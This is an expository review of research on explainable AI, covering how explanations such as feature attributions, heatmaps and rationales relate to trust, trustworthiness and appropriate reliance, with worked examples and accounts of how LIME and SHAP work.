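# Trustworthiness as a Goal of Explainable AI: When Explanations Justify Reliance and When Signs of Trust Mislead

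## Explanations, trust and reliance: the basic terms

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that looks for ways to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. Many current systems learn rules from data that are too numerous and complex for anyone to read. A person who has to act on an output sees little more than a number or a label. XAI methods add an explanation, meaning information that shows why the system produced that output.

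A loan officer at a bank is reviewing an application for 18,000 euros to buy a delivery van. The bank's system estimates a 31% chance of default, above the bank's usual limit of 20%. It also lists the main factors behind the score. Heavy existing debt and two missed payments raised the estimate, while eight years with one employer lowered it. The officer knows that the applicant missed those payments in a month spent in hospital, and has to decide whether to go along with the score. Does the list give the officer a good reason to do so, or does it just make the score easier to accept? Much of the research on explanations and trust addresses some version of this question.

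### Kinds of explanation

The officer's list is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the output. In a medical example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts flu, and the display marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A heatmap does the same for an image by colouring the regions that mattered most. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the output, for example that the applicant would have come in under the limit with 4,000 euros less debt. An explanation by similar examples shows past cases beside the new one, such as five earlier applicants with similar finances and whether each repaid. A rationale gives the reasons in ordinary language, and often the language model that produced the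 answer also writes the rationale. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Experiments often compare several of these. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles with an AI's answer and, depending on the group, a heatmap or a rationale.

What counts as an explanation depends on the audience. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, define a system as explainable to a given audience if it supplies details or reasons that make its workings clear to that audience. A list of several hundred weighted inputs may be a complete account of a simple model, but a loan officer couldn't use it.

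An explanation can also be clear but wrong about the system. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. If the applicant's postcode drove the score but the list shows missed payments, the list is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that many popular methods run this risk because they produce explanations after the fact, by approximating a system that is too complex to describe in full.

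### Where the goal came from

Ribeiro and colleagues worried that people will not use a model they do not trust. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Their best argument for explanations comes from a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on unseen test posts. LIME, their attribution method, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On a fresh collection of web pages on the same subjects, it got only 57.3% right. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, got 88.6% right on the original test and 69.0% on the web pages. The original test scores favored the first version, but crowd workers who saw the explanations were good at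 picking the second, which generalized better.

In May 2017 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI that ran until 2021. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Its stated aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page identifies these users as "future warfighters". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reproduces the programme's evaluation framework, in which explanations should first improve users' mental picture of the system and their performance, and appropriate trust should follow from those improvements.

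In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) trace the word "appropriately" back to the automation of the 1980s. Researchers then found that some users accepted plainly wrong advice from computer aids and that other operators ignored control systems they should have heeded. Muir proposed a model for calibrating trust in decision aids in 1987. In 1994 Lee and Moray described calibration as a correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do, which means that more trust is not better in itself.

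Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed trustworthiness first among nine goals for XAI, which also included fairness and privacy awareness. They noted that several authors called it the primary aim, but that only a small share of recent papers pursued it. They also doubted that inducing trust was enough to make a model explainable.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The same survey defines trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, object that this describes trust. They are right, since users can be confident in a system whether or not it deserves their confidence. The distinction matters because a bank that measured trustworthiness by its officers' confidence would have to count any explanation that reassured them as an improvement to the system.

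Trust is the attitude of being willing to depend on a system. Visser and colleagues draw on two earlier definitions. In organisational psychology, Mayer and colleagues (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and Lee and See (2004) applied the idea to automation. Both definitions require the person to have something at stake, so a loan officer who loses nothing when a loan goes bad can follow the score without trusting it.

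Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy if it works properly in a given context and a given person would be justified in believing that it does, though philosophers disagree about what that justification takes. A system can fail either condition. A score that predicts default well among salaried staff may do badly with seasonal farm workers. Or the score may be excellent, but the officer has seen no test results or track record, so believing in it would be a guess. Adding an explanation doesn't change the score's accuracy, but it can change the officer's grounds for believing in it. Explanations can also help people repair a model, which produces a different system, as when crowd workers improved Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier by striking out irrelevant words.

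Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. It often accompanies trust, but either can occur without the other. An officer may distrust the score and follow it because the branch manager insists, or trust it and still check every file. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Visser and colleagues cite Lee and Moray's finding that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so two officers who trust the score equally may use it quite differently.

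Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Many also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the AI was right when they did so. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example of how the same reliance rate can produce very different accuracy. In it, the AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7%. Their final accuracy is 100% if they override exactly the wrong outputs and correct them, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

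### Good reasons and good outcomes

Judging reliance by whether the AI turned out right can lead to different verdicts on identical decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications that match in every recorded detail. The AI recommends approving both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though nobody could have told the two apart when the decision was due. Fok and Weld also ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment then went badly.

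They call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which a person should accept the recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. If a person has historically been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even if its recommendation turns out to be a rare error.

Justified reliance is close to this but also requires the person to have good reasons at the time. An officer who decides by coin toss to follow the score, and whose system happens to be better than any officer, meets the strategy-graded standard without any grounds for relying on the system. Fok and Weld mention several possible grounds: the system's past performance, features of the case in hand (photographers know that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow), the kind of recommendation (some systems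 are rarely wrong when their answer is yes) and the explanation. An explanation is therefore useful only if it adds something to what the officer could already know from the other sources.

A person can have good reason to rely on a system and still get a bad outcome. A loan officer checks an applicant's accounts, knows how accurate the score has been for small tradespeople, and approves the loan as the score recommends. Six months later a fire destroys the applicant's van and business, and the applicant defaults. Another officer approves whatever the system recommends without opening the file, and the borrower repays. If we judge reliance only by outcomes, we would wrongly conclude that the careful officer relied too much on the system and the careless one relied on it appropriately.

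Experimenters mostly judge reliance by outcomes because right answers can be counted, while a participant's reasons are hard to determine. Good reasons should lead to good outcomes over many cases, but not necessarily in a single case.

### What accuracy is made of

Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its output is right. Let a be the share of right outputs that users follow, and r the share of wrong outputs that they replace with the right answer, which is called error recovery. Then the accuracy of the users' final decisions is

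accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

The formula makes no empirical claim. When each case has one right answer, a person can reach it only by following a right output or correcting a wrong one, and the formula adds the two.

Under the definition of r, a person must give the right answer, not just reject the AI's wrong one. The two can differ when there are more than two options. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and both can always tell when it is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both follow every right output and reject every wrong one, so their reliance looks equally good, but Avery's final accuracy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's is 55%.

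In an invented example with a yes-or-no decision, a system is right in 60 of 100 loan cases. Without explanations, loan officers follow 75% of its right outputs and correct 35% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 85% of the right outputs and correct 20% of the wrong ones.

| Per 100 cases, p = 0.6 | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 45 | 51 |
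| Wrong outputs corrected | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 26 | 32 |
| All outputs followed | 71 | 83 |
| Final accuracy | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy did not change. A researcher who recorded only agreement would see it rise from 71% to 83% and might report that explanations build trust. But the officers also let through six more errors per hundred cases. If those errors are bad loans, and a bad loan costs the bank more than refusing a good one, the bank is worse off. In both columns, the officers score slightly below the 60% they would get by accepting everything.

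Cohen and colleagues found this pattern in their puzzle experiment, also with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw rationales followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its errors. People who saw the AI's probabilities for each option followed 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. The formula gives accuracies of 57.0% and 60.5%, a difference of only 3.5 percentage points, although the recovery rates differ by 21.3 points. With 20 people in each group, the difference in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence for a general claim about rationales.

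Rising accuracy can mislead as well. If people in a yes-or-no task simply follow the AI more, by the same amount d whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy changes by p × d − (1 − p) × d, or (2p − 1) × d, where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right. This is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found almost exactly this among 240 people judging used-car prices with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. The fullest display added explanations and separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. From the barest display to the fullest, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while error recovery fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, even though participants had become more compliant and no better at telling right advice from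 wrong.

The measure a counts people as following the AI whenever their final answer matches a correct output, even when they would have given that answer anyway. To separate influence from coincidence, an experimenter has to collect each person's answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so.

### Two ways for a trust indicator to deteriorate

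A trust indicator is anything researchers or managers use to infer trust, such as a questionnaire score, a rate of agreement or continued use. It can deteriorate in two ways, which require different remedies.

Officers' trust in a system can fall, so that they rate it lower than before or consult it less. Whether that is bad depends on the system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that detailed explanations can reduce trust by alerting users to a system's limits, which is a failure if the aim was to increase trust but not if it was to help users know when to withhold it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, 10 trusted it to work in the real world.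 After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did. This drop in trust was justified, but because every student judged the same bad classifier, the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have left trust in a good one intact.

The other way is for the indicator to stop tracking whether the system deserves trust. Suppose officers rate two scoring systems on a seven-point scale, giving a 6 to the one that is right in 90% of cases and a 3 to the one that is right in 60%. The bank then adds fluent explanations to both, and both get a 6. The average has risen from 4.5 to 6, but the ratings no longer help anyone choose between the systems. If the ratings had instead dropped to 5 and 2, the average would have fallen, but the more accurate system would still have been rated higher.

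Reliance can also fail to track correctness from case to case within one system. Mishra and colleagues chose their car listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its photograph-based and specification-based verdicts agreed, so agreement carried no information about correctness. Showing people that the two verdicts agreed still made them follow the advice more, while showing them a disagreement left their decisions unchanged. On a dashboard, this increase in following the advice would look like growing trust, and only a comparison with the right answers would show that it was unwarranted.

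## Arguments about whether an explanation can justify reliance

Many papers on explainable AI assume that explanations make people trust a system. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) calls this the explainability-trust hypothesis and quotes a dozen papers that state it without reservation. As the paper words it, explainability is a suitable means of producing a stakeholder's trust in a system. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, such as its engineer, its user or a person whose loan depends on it.

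They reject the general claim that explanations increase trust, for three reasons. A person who already trusts the system completely cannot come to trust it more. An explanation can lower trust by revealing a fault, as the highlighted snow did with Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier. And a person who cannot follow the explanation, or cannot use it to judge the system, may not change their mind. Experiments had already found explanations that left trust unchanged or reduced it, but it was still unclear whether these three reasons accounted for the results.

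If an explanation reveals a real fault and people trust the system less as a result, a company that wants more customers may be disappointed, but a society that wants people to trust only reliable systems should not be. Kästner and colleagues take society's point of view, which leads them to focus on trustworthiness rather than trust.

### Trustworthy to whom

The two-part definition of trustworthiness introduced earlier comes from their paper. Condition (a) is that the system works properly in a given context, and condition (b) is that a given stakeholder would be justified in believing so. Condition (b) does not require the stakeholder to trust the system. A navigation system can be trustworthy to an elderly driver who knows that it works very reliably but still distrusts it. A racist system for assessing defendants fails condition (a), even if a judge trusts it greatly. The phrase "works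 properly" is deliberately vague. A hiring system that meets every written requirement but treats applicants unfairly does not work properly.

Because the definition mentions a stakeholder, a machine can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. Kästner and colleagues imagine a new cancer detector that its engineer understands in detail but an oncologist has no insight into. The detector might be trustworthy to the engineer but not to the oncologist. Developers can therefore make a system trustworthy to more people without changing its predictions, by giving those people grounds to believe in it.

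However, the oncologist's ignorance of the components matters in this example only if the oncologist has no other evidence that the detector is reliable. Suppose the oncologist has read a large published clinical trial in which the detector found nearly all the tumours and raised few false alarms. Kästner and colleagues use an internalist notion of justification, on which a person's justification depends on reasons available to that person, and the oncologist can cite the trial as a reason. An engineer who understands every component but has never tried the detector on patients may be in a worse position than the oncologist to justify relying on it.

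### From understanding a system to believing in it

In the same paper, Kästner and colleagues argue that accurate explanations can help justify a belief about how well a system works, because they aid understanding of the system, and that understanding often helps to justify the belief. They present this as a theoretical point, not an empirical one. That seems right about whether certain grounds would justify a belief. But whether a given explanation is accurate (many are not) and whether the oncologist understands anything from it are empirical questions.

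A reader who understands an accurate explanation of a system may still have no reason to think that the system works properly. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, using features such as the curve of the mouth. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photographs. A full account of that pattern would show how the network arrived at "criminal" for a particular face, but it would give a judge no reason to believe that the person had committed a crime.

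*Justifiability and AI* approaches this problem by distinguishing motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. The distinction comes from the philosophy of action. A list of the factors behind a credit score resembles a list of motivating reasons. The loan officer needs normative reasons, and must know something about credit to work them out from the list.

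Explaining one output also doesn't show that the whole system is reliable. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a system that put a 23-year-old man from Vietnam in the low-income group although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 belong to that group. A report on each input's influence showed that the output came mainly from his marital status, relationship and education, and not from his ethnicity or country of origin. This gives him some reason to stop suspecting that his ethnicity or origin decided the result. It doesn't show that his income is low, let alone that the system works properly for everyone else, which condition (a) requires.

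### Trust with the right cause

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) is more specific about what the reader needs besides the explanation itself. It defines a contract as any particular thing that a user counts on a system to do, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill that contract. A person's trust is warranted if it is caused by this trustworthiness.

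Suppose a well-funded company builds an accurate model and gives it a handsome interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface has unwarranted trust, even though the model is trustworthy, because the user would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for this, in which an experimenter measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures trust again. The more trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

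Trust can have the right cause in two ways. One, called intrinsic trust, comes from the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. It requires the user to understand how the system really reasons, and that reasoning has to match the user's prior idea of how to reason about the task. For example, someone who is sure that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to the answer can check that a classifier ignores commas. But a lay reader of a small decision tree for a specialist task may follow every branch and gain nothing, because they don't know what the branches should be.

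Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can come from experts, test sets or results in actual use. Here the user needs a reason to think that the tests resemble future cases.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest that explanations are uniquely suited to producing intrinsic trust in general users. Their own conditions for intrinsic trust make this difficult, because general users often have no settled idea of how the system should reason. An experienced dermatologist or loan officer has much more to compare an explanation with.

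Warrant in this sense concerns what causes a person's trust, whereas justification concerns the person's reasons for it. Suppose a loan officer relies on a published audit of the bank's credit score, but the auditors tested a different version without anyone at the bank knowing. The bank's version happens to be excellent, so the officer has good reasons for a true belief that the score is good, but would have believed the same of a bad one. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, ask for both justification and warrant to exclude this kind of luck. Mehrotra and colleagues note that appropriate trust need not be warranted, because a person's trust can match a system's trustworthiness without being caused by it.

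### A record in place of an explanation

According to computational reliabilism, a tested record can justify belief, so perhaps nobody needs the explanation. This is probably the most serious challenge to the idea that explanations justify reliance. It adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises it, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs in the relevant circumstances. People rely on their eyesight this way without knowing optics. Durán and Formanek first worked out the computational version for computer simulations, in *Grounds for trust* (2018). Many computations involve more steps than any person can survey, so a justification that required surveying every step would be unavailable for them.

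Durán extends the view to machine learning and considers three kinds of evidence: technical performance, fit with established scientific knowledge and practice, and scrutiny by other people. A high test score alone is not enough, or the face classifier would qualify. The classifier does badly on the second kind of evidence because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the classifier leaves out.

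An AI system called BenevolentAI did better when it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug raised the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. Durán and Pozzi count such debates among the things that justify belief in an output. But the system also produced a graph of how the drug acts on proteins involved in infection. Experts debating the drug seem to have little reason to ignore that graph, so explanations may be part of what they scrutinise.

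Durán and Pozzi also argue that explanations themselves need support. Many methods explain a complex model with a second, simpler one, so the reader needs a reason to think that the simpler model describes the complex one correctly. If only a third model could provide that reason, it would need the same kind of support, and so on without end. Testing the explanations against the system would end this regress, but then the justification would come from the test results.

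Other philosophers have reached the same disagreement through different arguments. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have good evidence from past cases. Ning Fan replied that the opacity of such systems rules out appropriate trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) finds Baron's argument stronger than Fan allows.

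In its simplest form, reliabilism does not require a person to know that an algorithm is reliable. Durán defines a person as justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends, without opening the file or seeing any test results, would therefore be justified as long as the score was in fact good. That is too generous if justified reliance means having good reasons at the time. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* holds that people responsible for using such a system must assess whether it is trustworthy rather than simply assume that its results are correct.

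The objection to explanations is fairly easy to repair. As Ferrario and Loi point out, computational reliabilists appeal to tested reliability, and an internalist can accept known test results as reasons like any other. The oncologist who has read the trial is then justified in relying on the system, unlike a colleague who has read nothing. The repaired objection is that test results are better reasons than explanations.

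Explanations can supply evidence about whether a model's test record is a good guide to its performance elsewhere. With Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, the explanations gave people a reason to doubt that its high test score would carry over to new web pages, and the score did not carry over. A reliabilist can correctly answer that the web pages, which were a better test, established the fault. But someone has to suspect the first test before going to the trouble of running a second.

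### Checking the system and checking the case

Ferrario and Loi side with the reliabilists on whether an explanation can increase a user's trust in the AI itself. On their account, trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring. An explanation therefore fosters trust only if it helps justify the user's belief that the system is trustworthy, if that belief causally depends on the system's trustworthiness, and if the belief leads the user to monitor the system less.

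They apply this to physicians. One physician has used a system many times, learned its patterns of error, discussed its workings with the engineers and now rarely checks it. This physician trusts the system in the full sense. Another checks it just as rarely, but because colleagues praised it and the screen is easy to use, so this trust is unjustified. A careful physician may believe the system is useful and still check it to catch obvious errors.

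Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can put anyone in the first physician's position. Engineers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but they need further tests to show that the repaired model is reliable. Ferrario and Loi add that it would be wrong to consider an explainable model with limited testing more reliable than an opaque one that had succeeded in far more cases, and more varied ones. A physician who studies the explanation of an output is monitoring the system, which by their definition cannot be a sign of trust.

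The last argument depends heavily on how trust is defined. Many people would say they trust a colleague whose work they still check. But the point about testing does not depend on that definition. Good test results are usually better evidence of a system's general reliability than explanations are.

Durán and Pozzi object to reliabilism on the grounds that a physician also has to decide about each individual patient. Suppose a generally reliable system declares a patient healthy who has cancer. Reliabilism allows for occasional errors, so the system still counts as reliable, and its record gives the physician as much confidence in this output as in any other.

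A narrower record would help, but it is not obvious how narrow it should be. A credit score may be right for 90% of all applicants, 70% of seasonal workers and 50% of seasonal workers who have recently moved house. The officer must then decide which figure to use for an applicant in all three groups. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Conee and Feldman complain that saying the reliability of "the relevant type" of process determines whether a belief is justified explains nothing. They compare it to saying that the suitable type of horse wins the race.

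According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, did well in the United States, although Durán adds that reports found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis, so an overall performance figure from American hospitals would have misled a doctor in Seoul.

An explanation can help users decide whether to rely on a model by showing what kind of case they are facing. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. It might, for example, be right for nearly all salaried applicants and wrong for nearly all self-employed ones. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it lets users tell when to follow the model.

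Ferrario and Loi give the example of an experienced dermatologist and an AI who disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The AI is more accurate on average than similarly experienced dermatologists, which favours following it. The dermatologist then sees from a heatmap that the pixels that most influenced the AI's answer lie far from the lesion. This is a good reason to set that answer aside in this case, despite the AI's record.

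A hypothetical example shows how much a heatmap could contribute. In it, the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 images. The highlighted pixels lie away from the lesion in 18 of the 900 images it gets right and 40 of the 100 it gets wrong. For simplicity, the example ignores the dermatologist's own opinion.

| Highlighted pixels | AI right | AI wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the lesion | 18 | 40 | 69% |
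| On the lesion | 882 | 60 | 6% |

When the highlights fall outside the lesion, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 10% to 69%, and the dermatologist should override it. When they fall on the lesion, the chance only drops from 10% to 6%. So if a system is usually right, a strange explanation can be a strong reason not to rely on an output, but a sensible one adds little to the support that the system's track record already provides. This is a problem for the hope that explanations will mainly give people reasons to accept outputs.

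The calculation also partly supports the reliabilist, because it requires a count of how often the highlights stray when the output is right and when it is wrong. Without that count, the dermatologist has to rely on background knowledge, which makes the inference plausible but leaves its strength unknown. So an explanation can justify a decision about a single case, but a record of how explanations relate to errors would make the justification much firmer.

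Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations may support a different kind of trust, the public's trust in the physician and the AI working together. If explanations help physicians notice errors, the pair becomes more reliable, and patients have more reason to trust it. To trust medical AI, patients therefore have to trust physicians to keep some doubt about it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* fits this into reliabilism by counting complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, as one indicator of reliability. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations improve such pairs.

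### When the search for an explanation runs out of time

Even a person who would benefit from an explanation may not get one. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that explanation can fail even when both parties are honest, rational, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a doctor. The engineer would do well to begin with second opinions, which doctors know about, but starts with the mathematics instead. The consultation ends before they connect the model to second opinions.

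Their model represents a person's knowledge as a network of concepts. The explainer knows N concepts and wants to convey one that the listener lacks. The listener already knows k of the others. The explainer tries out concepts one at a time, and as soon as one turns out to be shared, the explanation succeeds and both parties receive a benefit B. Each attempt has a cost. On average, the search takes

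N / (k + 1) attempts.

With 300 concepts and 10 shared ones, that makes about 27 attempts. With only 2 shared ones it makes 100.

Neither party knows k, and each failure is evidence that it is smaller than they had hoped. If they start out thinking that every amount of overlap is equally likely, they estimate a 1/2 chance that the first attempt will succeed. After one failure the chance is 1/3, after two it is 1/4, and so on. They should stop when the chance multiplied by B no longer exceeds the effort of another attempt. If that effort is slightly less than a tenth of B, they should give up after nine failures. With 10 shared concepts among the remaining 299, nine attempts in a row fail about 73% of the time, so two sensible people will usually give up on an explanation they could have found. People who begin with a confident estimate of their overlap persist longer.

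Truong and colleagues conclude that trust without explanation may always be necessary, and that AI systems should earn it through verifiable track records in particular domains, as calculators have. They consider such trust inferior to explanation, because a person who merely accepts an output can't easily adapt it or pass it on. They also worry that people will come to trust language models because of fluent but spurious explanations, and will then ask for fewer genuine ones.

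Several of the assumptions behind this result make explaining easier than it is in real life. Every concept in the explainer's network connects to every other, and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. Truong and colleagues therefore regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of explaining.

Other assumptions make the explainer's task harder, and the result depends on them. Each attempt takes effort and the benefit is limited, so at some point the explainer should stop. After a failed attempt, the explainer can infer that the overlap is probably smaller, but not where to look next. In an actual conversation, the doctor can say "I know what a second opinion is, is it like that?", and a language model can ask about the doctor's background before it begins. Either would shorten the search considerably.

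The claim that greater expertise makes explanation harder also requires the overlap to stay the same size as the explainer's knowledge grows. If an explainer has 3,000 concepts instead of 300 and shares 100 instead of 10, the average search only rises from about 27 attempts to 30. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so their overlap with any given reader may well grow with their knowledge.

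The model is also about conveying a concept rather than showing why a system produced a particular output, and it does not test whether the explanation is faithful. The model gives good reason to think that people will sometimes have to decide without an explanation because nobody found one in time. The mathematics does not support the much stronger claim that this need will be permanent for AI systems in general.

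### Trust or only reliance

Some philosophers would deny that what remains in such cases is trust. Durán and Pozzi survey the dispute. We feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret, but not when a light bulb fails. Ryan and Hatherley argue that genuine trust involves goodwill or moral obligation from the one we trust, and that people can only rely on an AI system because it has neither. Bryson adds that talk of trusting machines helps companies to blame their products for harm that the companies should answer for. In reply, Nickel holds that a physician who hands part of a decision to an AI places its developers under an obligation, and Sutrop argues that trust in AI is really trust in the people who build and use it. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, likewise wants both a system and the social setting around it to deserve trust. Still, people do treat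 AI as something they can trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Whether we call it trust or reliance, a loan officer needs good reasons for acting on a credit score. The choice of words matters more once the score has done some harm, because a refused applicant can demand an apology from the bank but not from a piece of software.

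## Technical tests of whether explanations describe what the system did

A dermatologist who overrides the AI because its heatmap highlights the wrong patch of skin assumes that those pixels drove the answer. If they didn't, the highlights don't show how the AI went wrong. A count of past cases might still show that such highlights tend to accompany errors, but the dermatologist would then be relying on that correlation, and the heatmap would only signal a likely error without explaining it. An unfaithful explanation gives no ground for reliance, however clear it is, and readers usually can't tell that it is unfaithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani found in 2020 that misleading explanations raised users' trust in an untrustworthy model.

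*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that the problem is built into any method of explaining a complex model with a simpler one. If the simple model matched the complex one completely, people could read the simple model instead, and there would be no black box left to explain. So the simple model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is true of whole models, but not necessarily of single outputs. A simple model may match a complex one closely for applicants much like the van buyer and fail elsewhere, and researchers can measure how close the local match is.

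### How LIME works

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on their newsgroup classifier, aims for this kind of local match. Suppose the classifier labels a message "Atheism". LIME treats the message as a list of words, each present or absent, and creates thousands of variants by deleting words at random. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the probability of "Atheism". It then fits a linear model to the results, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the probability or subtracts one, and variants closer to the original message count for more. The fitted weights are the explanation. If the probability drops whenever "Posting" is missing, "Posting" gets a large weight. (The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.)

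In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the variants z, f(z) is the classifier's output and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

An explanation of this kind can only mention features that the variants switch on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every patch is sepia, so no selection of patches can explain the label. The linear model may also fit badly if the classifier's output is highly nonlinear even among close variants. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the size of the remaining error to estimate faithfulness and showing that estimate to the user.

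### How SHAP works

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. For each feature, SHAP measures how much the expected prediction changes when the feature's value becomes known, then averages that change over every order in which the features could become known.

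In a simplified version of the van buyer's case, the score of 31% risk of default has only two inputs, debt and missed payments. The score averages 12% across all applicants, 20% among those with debts like the buyer's, and 16% among those with the same missed payments.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Debt adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then missed payments | 8 points | 11 points |
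| Missed payments, then debt | 15 points | 4 points |
| Average | 11.5 points | 7.5 points |

The two averages add up to 19 points, exactly the gap between 12% and 31%. The general formula for the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over all the sets of features that leave out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. With two features, both weights are 1/2, which gives the averages in the table. With 20 features there are more than a million sets of known features to consider, so software usually estimates the values from samples.

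Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must sum to the prediction, a feature missing from the input must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or third condition.

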